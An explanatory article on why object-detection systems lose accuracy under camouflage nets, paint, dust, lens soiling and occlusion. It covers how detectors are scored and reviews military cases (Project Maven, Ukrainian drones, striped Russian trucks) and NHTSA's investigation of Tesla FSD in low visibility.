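# Why object-recognition systems fail abruptly under camouflage, dirt and occlusion, and how to test for it

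## How a detector decides, and what camouflage and dirt take away

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that finds and names objects in a picture. Driver-assistance systems use it to pick out pedestrians and other vehicles, robots use it to locate things they have to grasp or avoid, and military researchers work on detectors that can tell one type of armoured vehicle from another. The software, called a detector, learns from photographs in which people have marked the objects. Those photographs often show the objects in plain view, but in the field a net may hang over a truck, its wheels may throw up dust, or mud may have dried on the lens. Accuracy can then fall a long way. To judge such a fall, one needs to know what a detector computes, how people score it, and what a net or mud removes from the picture.

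### From a picture of a truck to a line in a list

A detector turns a photograph of a truck parked at the edge of a wood into a list of detected objects. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines each entry as a box (its position, width and height), a class, such as "truck" or "bus", from a fixed set, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A detector first computes features. A neural network passes the image through a series of layers to produce a coarse grid, called the feature map. Each position in the grid holds a list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. Training, not hand-written rules, determines what these numbers represent. It adjusts the network until they help separate trucks from buses and woodland in the training pictures. The numbers may track wheel arches or the straight top edge of a cargo box, but they may also track something less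 useful, such as the kind of road where trucks tend to stand.

Next, the detector proposes candidate boxes. In the well-known Faster R-CNN design, the network typically places nine template boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at every position of the feature map. A map of 50 by 30 positions would give 13,500 candidates, nearly all containing only background such as leaves and grass. The network scores each candidate for whether it contains any object and shifts its edges for a better fit. Several good candidates will lie on the same truck, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily, reducing thousands of boxes to hundreds. A second stage then scores the remaining boxes against every class, including "background".

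Other designs use fewer steps. The original YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. Its score is the product of three terms: the probability that an object is there, the probability of the class given an object, and the quality of the box. Moderate reductions therefore compound, so three terms of 0.9 give about 0.73, while three terms of 0.7 give only 0.34. DETR, which is built on the transformer (the architecture behind large language models), fills a fixed number of slots and labels the unused ones "no object". It needs neither template boxes nor duplicate removal, as *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) explains in its review of such designs.

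A detector of this kind produces far more scored candidates than there are objects. *A Survey of Self-Supervised and Few-Shot Object Detection* (2021) describes the usual way to shorten the list, which is to discard candidates that score below a confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the best box on the truck scores 0.62, so the detector reports the truck. If a net over the truck lowers the best score to 0.46, the detector reports nothing, just as it would for a photograph of the wood with no truck in it.

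The threshold has no natural value. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) counted every detection scoring above 0.05 in its fixed-threshold analysis, while *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) cites a video system that keeps only detections scoring above 0.8. The netted truck would be detected at the first threshold and missed at the second. Oksuz and colleagues also found that the best threshold varies a lot between classes and between detectors.

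### Counting right and wrong reports

Scoring a detector starts with checking whether its box is in the right place. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the reported box and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. They share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A box typically counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, according to *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for examining vision models.

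Occlusion, where something in front of an object or on it hides part of it, can already cause problems at this step. If a net covers the rear half of the truck and the detector draws its box around the visible front half, the IoU with the whole truck is at most 0.5. That just fails, so the truck counts as missed even though the detector found it.

Three kinds of error matter here:

- A miss is an object that is present but not reported.
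- A false alarm is a report with no matching object behind it.
- A misnaming is a report in the right place with the wrong class.

Standard scoring does not distinguish a mislabelled object from a missed one. Under the rule in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a report is correct only if the overlap is sufficient and the class matches. A truck reported as a bus therefore counts as two errors, a false alarm for buses and a missed truck. The distinction matters to the person watching the screen, because a truck labelled "bus" is still marked there.

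Suppose a test contains 20 trucks and the detector makes 20 "truck" reports, of which 16 are correct and 4 are false alarms. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Recall is the share of real trucks that the detector found, which here happens to be 16 out of 20 as well. Raising the threshold might leave 12 correct reports and 1 false alarm, so precision would rise to 92% and recall would fall to 60%. Neither number means much without the other and the threshold used.

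Researchers mostly summarize all this as mean average precision (mAP). For each class, they vary the threshold across its range, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision. The mAP is the mean over all classes, and papers in this field report it on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. The usual form also averages over ten cutoffs for box accuracy, from an IoU of 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

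mAP is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a poor guide to what one of them will do in a field with its threshold already set. Oksuz and colleagues construct hypothetical detectors with the same average precision of 0.5. One finds half the objects and raises no false alarms, and another finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each. A second weakness they list matters more for dirt and dust: average precision depends on the order of the scores and ignores their level. Imagine a film of dust that halves every score and leaves the order alone. mAP would not move. A system with its threshold at 0.5 would lose every object it had, because no halved score could exceed 0.5.

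That is an extreme case, and real dust will also disturb the order. Still, *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) also argues that mAP gives little idea of how likely a detector is to miss something. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know its recall and false alarms at the threshold it will actually use.

### On the object

Nets, branches, paint, mud and debris change or cover the object itself. The best direct evidence of how much this harms detection comes from Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles in 15 classes, then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets and multi-spectral camouflage (covers meant to work in bands such as infrared as well as visible light).

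The detector scored 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles, 54.1 on vehicles under foliage, 60.4 under nets and 75.4 under multi-spectral covers. For multi-spectral covers, the researchers could find pictures of only four of the seven vehicle types. Their explanation for the scores is that foliage and nets hide parts of the vehicle and break up its silhouette, which disrupts the edges and shapes the detector relies on. Multi-spectral covers change the surface texture but leave most of the contour unchanged. Camouflage also lowers the contrast between vehicle and background.

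If this explanation is right, paint should behave more like the multi-spectral covers, because it alters texture and contrast but hides no edges. Thick mud or rubble should behave more like the nets. Stein and colleagues did not test either prediction.

It also matters which parts are hidden. The photographs in this test were mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles stayed clearly visible, and the researchers say that naming the vehicle was harder than finding it. Six of the seven types have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. They differ in smaller details, which a modest amount of netting can cover. The drop in mAP therefore probably reflects many misnamed vehicles as well as missed ones.

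A net can make a detector fail for two reasons. The first is that no detector can recover from a single picture what an opaque cover hides. The second is that the detector has never learned to use some of the information that is still visible, because no vehicle in its training pictures looked like that. Researchers call this second problem domain shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The two problems are hard to tell apart by eye, but Stein and colleagues partly separated them. When they added artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set, the score on the same real test photographs rose from 56.8 to 69.9 over all camouflage types together, so at least those 13.1 points of the loss cannot have come from missing information.

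### In the air

Dust, fog, smoke and spray between the camera and the object weaken the light from the object and add stray light, which reduces contrast. In an even haze, contrast falls exponentially with distance: C = C₀ · e^(−βd), where C₀ is the contrast at close range, d is the distance and β is the density of the haze. If the haze halves a truck's contrast at 100 metres, it leaves a quarter at 200 metres and a sixteenth at 400.

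Dust spread evenly through the air usually hides fine texture first, because texture has little contrast, and a strong outline against the sky last. Distant objects lose far more contrast than near ones in the same picture. The dust cloud behind a moving vehicle is uneven, however, and may hide one truck completely while leaving the next clearly visible.

### On the lens

Material on the lens or its cover, which engineers call soiling, degrades a region of the image regardless of what is behind it. A speck of mud covers the same number of pixels whether a truck is 10 metres away or 200, but at 200 metres the speck may hide the whole truck.

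A camera's exposure to dirt and weather depends on where it is mounted. In *WoodScape*, a set of driving images from wide-angle cameras, Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019) note that a car's front camera sits behind the windshield, while the cameras around the body are usually open to the weather. They divide soiling into opaque, typically from mud and dust, and transparent, typically from water and ice, but note that water often produces opaque regions too.

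The substance is thus a poor guide, and Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, define the grades by what remains visible:

| Grade | What remains of the image region | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Lines and structure hold; colours shift in tone, objects may blur | A light deposit of dust |
| Semi-transparent | Objects are visible but deformed, with bent lines or unrecognisable colours | More dust, water drops |
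| Opaque | Nothing behind the soiling | Mud, a leaf, a badly distorting drop |

Transparent soiling mostly reduces texture and sharpness, while opaque soiling hides everything in its region, including the outline and parts. The rest of the picture may be fine, as *SoilingNet* (2019) points out, and a detector may work normally there.

The boundaries between grades are unclear. Beránek and colleagues checked the 5,000 publicly released WoodScape soiling images and found about 1,375 affected by inconsistent labels, with similar scenes marked transparent in one place and semi-transparent in another. This inconsistency makes it harder to relate accuracy to the amount of dirt.

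Soiling also differs from bad weather in that it tends to stay in place, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), so it obscures the same part of each frame until it is cleaned off. Papers don't always distinguish the two. *SoildNet* (2019), for example, lists fog as a type of soiling, along with mud and oil. Dust can act in all three places at once. On the truck it changes the colour, in the air it lowers contrast with distance, and on the lens it blurs a fixed region. The phrase "dusty conditions" in a test report therefore doesn't identify which of these effects was tested.

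### Camouflage for people and patterns for machines

Ordinary camouflage is designed to hide things from people, but it also hampers a detector, because the detector depends on some of the same outlines and contrasts. Researchers have computed other patterns specifically to make a model miss or misname an object that a person may see clearly. Separate work, such as *ObjectSeeker* (2022), develops defences against these patterns. Results for ordinary camouflage do not carry over to computed patterns, or vice versa, so a detector that copes with nets may still be fooled by a computed pattern, and a defence against computed patterns may not help with mud. From here on, we cover nets, dirt and dust.

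### A large loss and an abrupt one

Over all three camouflage types, the detector of Stein and colleagues fell from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP. That is a large loss, nearly 30 points. (The two scores come from different photographs, so some of the gap may reflect the pictures.) It is tempting to call it a collapse, but two numbers cannot show how the accuracy got from one to the other. Here are two invented detectors that start and finish at about those values as a net covers more of the vehicle:

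| Share of vehicle covered | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, mAP | 87 | 81 | 75 | 69 | 63 | 57 |
| Detector B, mAP | 87 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 60 | 57 |

Detector A loses a steady 6 points at every step. Detector B fails abruptly, losing 24 of its 30 lost points between 30% and 40% coverage, which is a fifth of the range. In a trial at 30% coverage, B would score 15 points higher than A and look safer, but with a little more netting it would score lower.

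An abrupt loss is a steep drop in performance as severity increases, where severity is a measured amount of degradation, such as the share of the object that is covered. Finding one requires measurements at several levels of severity, whereas comparing two conditions is enough to show a large loss. Stein and colleagues sorted their test photographs by type of camouflage, not by amount, so their result is equally consistent with detectors A and B.

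## What has failed in military use

Stein and colleagues could measure how much a camouflage net reduces a detector's performance because they trained the detector and chose the test photographs themselves. Armed forces seldom publish comparable measurements. The public record consists mostly of remarks by officers, figures that one journalist obtained and others repeated, and interviews with people who build drones. Neither of its two most quoted figures, 25% for a US Air Force program and 30% for the Pentagon's Project Maven, resulted from camouflage.

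### The Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program (originally reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile that its sensor viewed at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

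A change in viewing angle can greatly affect detection. From an oblique angle, a missile on its launcher shows wheels, a cab and a long side. From above, it looks like little more than a rectangle, and a detector that learned only the oblique view has no basis for recognizing it. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls this brittleness and traces it to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. The change in angle causes a domain shift, just as a net does. Simpson also blamed the training data. Defense One points out that better data are hard to get because pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every side than Chinese or Russian missiles.

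Simpson worried more about the program's stated confidence, which was 90% even though only about 25% of its reports were correct. He called it "confidently wrong". Raising the confidence threshold, the usual way to remove false reports, would probably have done little, because the wrong reports had high scores too.

The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so nobody can say how much of the failure each one caused. Defense One calls the change a "subtle tweak", which seems to understate it. Simpson gave no score for the easy condition, so the size of the loss is unknown. He also didn't say what "accurate" meant, and "25 percent" could describe two very different programs. One finds a quarter of the missiles and reports nothing else, which gives it 25% recall and 100% precision. The other finds every missile but adds three false alarms for each, which gives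 it 100% recall and 25% precision. An operator would need to treat these two programs very differently.

Defense One describes a test and mentions no field use, and Simpson's remarks don't mention nets, dust or mud. In 2026, however, Air Force Times repeated the 25% as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", in an article that also quotes a Ukrainian drone maker on camouflage.

### Project Maven in the snow

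Project Maven, begun in 2017, is the Pentagon's main effort to have software find objects in drone video, satellite photographs and other imagery. The accuracy figures people usually cite for it come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, though later articles report them slightly differently. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software is closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Two years later, Air Force Times applies the 84% and 60% figures to "objects" in general, says the software falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and attributes the numbers to Pentagon data.

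York's version is older and more specific than the other, so it is safer to rely on. It supports a claim about tanks in snow, but not the broader claim that Maven loses half its accuracy whenever visibility is poor. It offers even less support for the same loss under camouflage.

Even for snow, the published figures don't include how well the soldiers did on the same snowy pictures, so we can't tell which remedy is needed. If the soldiers' score fell from 84% to 45%, most of the trouble would lie in the pictures. A better detector could then recover only part of the loss, and the remedy would be a different sensor. If their score stayed at 80%, the pictures contained enough information and the software had not learned to use it, so the remedy would be more snowy training pictures.

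It is also unclear whether the snow was on the tanks, on the ground around them or still falling. The drop from 60% to 30% is large, but two conditions are too few to tell whether it was abrupt.

Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) describes the first deployments less favorably. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book by Kraus (2026), special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

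An accuracy of 80% and an error rate above 50% can both be correct, because the two figures come from different places and may count different things. If a stretch of video contains 100 vehicles, an algorithm that finds 80 of them and raises 120 false alarms has a recall of 80%, but only 40% of its detections are correct. Either number could appear in a press report as "accuracy".

*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says that in Ukraine the algorithms also struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Nothing was hiding those tanks, but they lacked a part that tanks in ordinary photographs have. A net can have the same effect by covering that part. Repairs may take a lot of data, since training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review. It also reports that in 2021–22 the project cut more than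 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

Every branch of the US armed forces now uses Maven, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. Kraus reports this growth but gives no newer accuracy rate, and wider use is weak evidence of how well Maven works in snow. By 2022 US staff were already using it, with people in the loop, to pass Ukraine dozens of possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. A system used this way can be useful even if it misses a lot. The 60% and 30% figures describe algorithms from 2024 or earlier, and today's may be much better or may still have trouble with snow.

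### Camouflaged targets in Ukraine

The closest thing to a field figure on the effect of camouflage comes from Ihor Matviyuk, who directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. In 2026 he told Military Times (in comments published by Air Force Times) that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives where targets are in the open.

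Matviyuk has seen such systems at work and has no obvious reason to play down a technology that his own company develops, but his account is an impression, not a test result. He didn't say how many targets he had in mind, what cameras the drones carried or how far they were from the targets. He also gave no rate for uncovered vehicles, so we don't know what share of the failures camouflage caused. "Capture" probably means locking on, when the drone's software fixes on an object and begins to follow it, and this can fail for reasons other than a net, such as distance. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer as saying that the cameras on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed, can't recognize targets at 500 metres.

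Matviyuk made his remark in an article about the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 people in February 2026. On present evidence, that strike was not a recognition failure. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of it but thought the missile had almost certainly flown to coordinates it was given, and former military officials told the news site Semafor that outdated data from human analysts were to blame. The Pentagon had not given an official explanation when the article appeared.

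The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, is more optimistic about AI's ability to handle camouflage. Its study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists among its key findings that AI software "counters decoys and camouflage", which can deceive the human eye. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. It gives the average range of target recognition in combat as 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres. This is hard to reconcile with the manufacturer's complaint about 500 metres, but cameras and drones vary, so both figures may be right for the equipment they describe.

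This finding seems to contradict Matviyuk, and it also fits poorly with the rest of the CSIS study. A later chapter names decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition and says they confound both algorithms and human operators. Elsewhere, the study lists difficulty tracking camouflaged targets among the reasons Ukraine is introducing autonomy slowly.

The claims may both be true, because Matviyuk gives a share of all targets while the CSIS finding compares software with the human eye. If a tired operator watching a video feed found 30 of 100 camouflaged vehicles and the software found 45, the software would counter camouflage in the sense that it beat the operator, but it would still capture less than half of the vehicles. Kraus mentions a live US raid in which a Maven algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners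 had noticed. One success among many wrong detections doesn't establish a rate, but it shows that software can sometimes detect a target in vegetation that people miss.

CSIS also reports that the models need constant updates from the battlefield, and that Ukrainian engineers retrain them often because the other side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. A model may therefore cope with the nets in its latest training footage but fail on next season's. Matviyuk and the people CSIS interviewed could have been describing the same software at different points in this cycle of changing camouflage and retraining.

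Matviyuk's figure and the CSIS finding don't have to conflict. But CSIS gives no detection rate, and some of its interviewees sell the software. Its finding also combines two different errors. Nets tend to cause misses, while inflatable tanks cause false alarms, and a detector can improve on one while getting worse on the other. On how many camouflaged targets a system finds, Matviyuk's rough figure is better evidence than CSIS's general claim.

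Ukraine's Ministry of Defence may already have the means to settle this. Its Avengers team, which develops software to analyse drone footage, built a validation dataset (images kept out of training and used to check a model). For a given type of Russian tank, the dataset includes images of it in different colours, camouflaged, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Comparing scores on those images with scores on tanks in plain view would be much more informative than any of the accounts above. CSIS describes the dataset but reports no scores from it.

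### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023 satellite images showed car tyres on top of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s with tyres around the upper fuselage, and some of the Tu-95s also had them along the wings. The tyres appeared just after news that Ukraine had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. The War Zone took the timing as a strong sign that the tyres were meant to confuse the targeting systems of incoming missiles.

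The next year, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this account when she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" during a discussion of AI. She said that tyres on a plane's wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to identify the plane in a picture taken from above. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her remark as confirmation by the US military.

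Moore's remark describes what tyres do to models but doesn't establish why Russia put them on the aircraft. Business Insider notes that some observers thought the tyres might be shields, and SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* reports that Russia has never explained them. Russia may have intended them both to shield the aircraft and to confuse the models.

Moore's statement is also hard to apply to the missiles because it was about computer vision models in general. An image-matching seeker compares its camera view with a stored picture of the target or its surroundings, whereas a learned detector has no single stored picture. Tyres could disrupt the seeker by making the scene differ from the stored picture, or the detector by breaking up the outline and surface of the wing. A result for one kind of system wouldn't carry over to the other.

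She gave no figure. Her wording suggests that someone had tried this on actual models, perhaps several, but the reports don't include the names of the models, the number of tyres, the resolution of the pictures or how often the models failed. "Difficulty" could mean that a model missed the plane altogether or that it found the plane with a lower score.

### Striped trucks

By early June 2026, photographs were circulating of Russian military trucks painted with bold black and white stripes. The stripes resemble the dazzle camouflage that Allied navies used in the First World War to make a ship's speed and course harder to judge. Ukraine had been stepping up its drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One drone used in that campaign, the US-made Hornet, runs software trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai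 sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article that draws on The Telegraph.

The argument that the stripes work is based on how detectors learn. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a model learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. He said the stripes would certainly affect a model's performance if they were missing from its training data. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, made the same argument and thought the paint might be more effective than many people realize. He said the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", another way of describing domain shift.

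This reasoning is sound, but it predicts only some loss, which could be anything from a slightly lower score to a missed detection. The results of Stein and colleagues suggest that paint should do less damage than nets because it leaves the contour unchanged. But stripes also add strong edges across the vehicle, so the comparison may understate their effect.

The published accounts don't establish whether the stripes confuse the drones, because none gives a detection rate for striped trucks against plain ones or a count of how many striped trucks the drones passed over or hit. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a page from Humphreys's own group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, asserts the effect in its title and states that experts confirm it, but the evidence it offers is his argument to RFE/RL. A simple trial with a few dozen trucks, photographed before and after painting, would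 provide better evidence than all the quotations.

Some people doubt that the stripes matter while humans choose the targets. Defence Express, a Ukrainian outlet quoted by Lrytas, expects them to have only a minor psychological effect on a drone operator who can see the truck. An operator with a thermal camera might not notice them. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike.

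Defence Express is probably right about a truck that is already on the operator's screen. But the Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and then attacks it without further steering, so one operator could oversee several drones. If the software fails to flag a striped truck, an operator who is watching several feeds may never look at it, and so can't correct the miss. How much the stripes matter therefore depends on how far operators rely on the flags. According to an Economist article that Infobae published in Spanish in July, most combat drones still have a remote human pilot, but software will probably take over more of the work as drone numbers grow.

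De Cubber pointed out a danger in training the detector to ignore paint. A model trained on military buses shouldn't generalise to school buses. Military and civilian vehicles share these roads, and colour helps tell them apart. A detector that accepts a truck of the right shape in any colour will miss fewer striped trucks but mistake more civilian trucks for military ones. For a weapon, the second error is worse, so the developers can't simply make the model more tolerant.

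Developers can add striped trucks to the training data. Humphreys expects this to lead to a cycle in which developers retrain on thousands of images of the new paint and the other side then changes it. RFE/RL describes a more recent photograph of a truck with a swirling pattern, which suggests the cycle has already begun. The Economist's article also expects any single pattern to lose its value once it is common enough to appear in training data. Brave1's spokesman confirmed that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics. A Brave1 spokesman later told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster. That may be true, but Brave1 has an interest in saying so and published nothing to support it.

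The speed of the cycle depends on how quickly developers can get suitable pictures. Humphreys assumes thousands of images, and real photographs of a new pattern will be scarce in its first weeks. Stein and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance with artificially camouflaged pictures, so developers may not always have to wait for real ones. In either case, a good score against camouflage soon goes out of date, because a test passed in May did not include the stripes that appeared in June.

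### Debris and mud

None of these cases involves mud, dust or rubble lying on the object. The closest is in combat footage from January 2024 that the Institute for the Study of War describes. A Russian Lancet-3, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

The footage can't establish that the detector mistook debris for a vehicle. After locking on, the software has to follow the object from one frame to the next, and it can lose the object even if it identified it correctly at the start. A mechanical fault or interference is also possible. The debris was a separate pile, so the incident is little evidence of how detectors handle a vehicle that is itself covered in rubble.

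The institute also observes that footage of Lancet-3 strikes shows hits on some artillery and rocket launchers but no attempts on camouflaged targets. This is weak evidence too, because armies choose which videos to release, and an operator who couldn't find a camouflaged gun would have no strike to show. The military record on dirty lenses is equally thin. CSIS mentions sensor malfunctions in harsh weather and says fog, rain and snow make cameras and infrared sensors less effective, but it gives no numbers.

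The table grades each case by the kind of evidence behind it.

| Case | What changed | Reported result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force test, 2021 | Sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles | Right about 25% of the time, with 90% confidence | Official statement |
| Project Maven, 2024 | Snow, or bad conditions generally | Down from about 60% to 30% or less; human analysts 84%, with no figure for snow | Measurement, known second-hand |
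| Matviyuk on automatic targeting, 2026 | Camouflage | Less than half of targets captured | Practitioner's account |
| CSIS on recognition software | Camouflage and decoys | Software counters them; no rate | Practitioners' accounts |
| Tyres on aircraft: effect on models | Tyres on the wings | Many models have difficulty; no rate | Official statement |
| Tyres on aircraft: Russia's purpose | Tyres on the wings and fuselage | To confuse missiles, or to shield the aircraft | Expert inference |
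| Striped trucks, 2026 | Paint | Some loss expected; no rate | Expert inference |
| Lancet-3, 2024 | Unknown | One drone left its target and hit debris | Expert inference from video |

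## What has failed on roads and work sites

The public record is better for roads than for battlefields, partly because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was running. These reports led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is probably the best public case of a camera system failing in dust, fog and glare with little or no warning.

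FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar only added noise. During the same transition, Tesla developed a degradation monitor, which is meant to detect when the images are too poor for the driving software. NHTSA's investigation is mostly about whether this monitor works.

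### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles on October 17, 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the others were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

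On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The count had risen to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this second stage, lists six more recent incidents for analysis because they may be related.

The agency also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 the concern was that FSD failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that the monitor fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The later description is a more useful standard for a driver-assistance system, because no camera can detect a pedestrian through thick enough dust, but the system could still warn the driver that its view is obscured.

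In most of the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the camera monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA then learned from Tesla's responses of more crashes in similar surroundings, where the monitor again detected nothing or alerted the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

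If FSD was tracking the car ahead and then lost it, the software had earlier evidence that something was there. If it never detected the car, the road may have looked empty. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes were of each kind, or how many involved dust rather than glare or fog.

An investigation does not establish that there is a defect. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, and it may still decide against one (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

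The nine crashes don't give a failure rate either. Calculating one would require the number of miles driven with FSD in dust, fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. The number of vehicles is a poor substitute, because many of the 3.2 million may rarely be driven with FSD. Musk put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

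The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The file also covers only crashes, so it leaves out every occasion when the monitor gave a timely alert and the driver took over. It is good evidence that the failure happens, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

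### How much time a warning leaves

The time a car has to respond to an obstacle is the distance at which the system recognises it, divided by the speed at which the car approaches it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car has 5 seconds to respond to a stationary vehicle recognised at 150 metres. If dust cuts that distance to 40 metres, the car has 1.3 seconds.

To see what these times mean, suppose the driver needs 1.5 seconds to start braking and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 45 metres before the brakes come on and another 64 metres before it stops, for a total of 109 metres.

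| Recognition distance | Time available at 30 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 5.0 s | Stops with 41 m to spare |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | Hits at about 41 km/h |
| 70 m | 2.3 s | Hits at about 84 km/h |
| 40 m | 1.3 s | Hits at 108 km/h, before braking starts |

A detector can lose range gradually and still cause a sudden change in safety. If the recognition distance falls from 150 to 110 metres, the driver loses only spare room. If it falls another 40 metres, the outcome changes from a stop to a crash at highway speed.

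Automatic braking would help, but not enough at the shortest distance. Even if the car braked the instant it recognised the obstacle at 40 metres, it would hit it at about 66 km/h. With a driver who needs 1.5 seconds, the car would have to be going no faster than about 55 km/h to stop in time. (A moving vehicle ahead is easier. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap closes at only 10, and 40 metres leaves 4 seconds.)

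A useful alert therefore has to respond to the poor visibility, before any obstacle is visible. Suppose a dust cloud hangs across the road 150 metres ahead, with a stopped car inside it. The monitor takes 1 second to detect the cloud and sound an alert, and an inattentive driver takes another 2.5 seconds to look up and take control. That leaves the driver 1.5 seconds to start slowing before entering the dust. If the monitor reacts only when the stopped car comes into view at 40 metres, the crash happens before the driver has taken control.

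Glare can be harder to anticipate than a cloud. A car that comes over a hill into low sun may lose its view of the road almost at once, so even a fast monitor might not give a driver enough time. The system would have to slow the car by itself, or do so before the crest.

### The July 2026 questions

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several cover exactly the quantities in this calculation. Tesla must give the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It must also state how long the system takes to detect an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

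Where conditions vary in severity, the agency wants each result reported with the measured level, such as visibility range or fog density. Those measurements would show whether FSD loses its range steadily as fog thickens or loses most of it suddenly at some density, which none of the crash reports can show.

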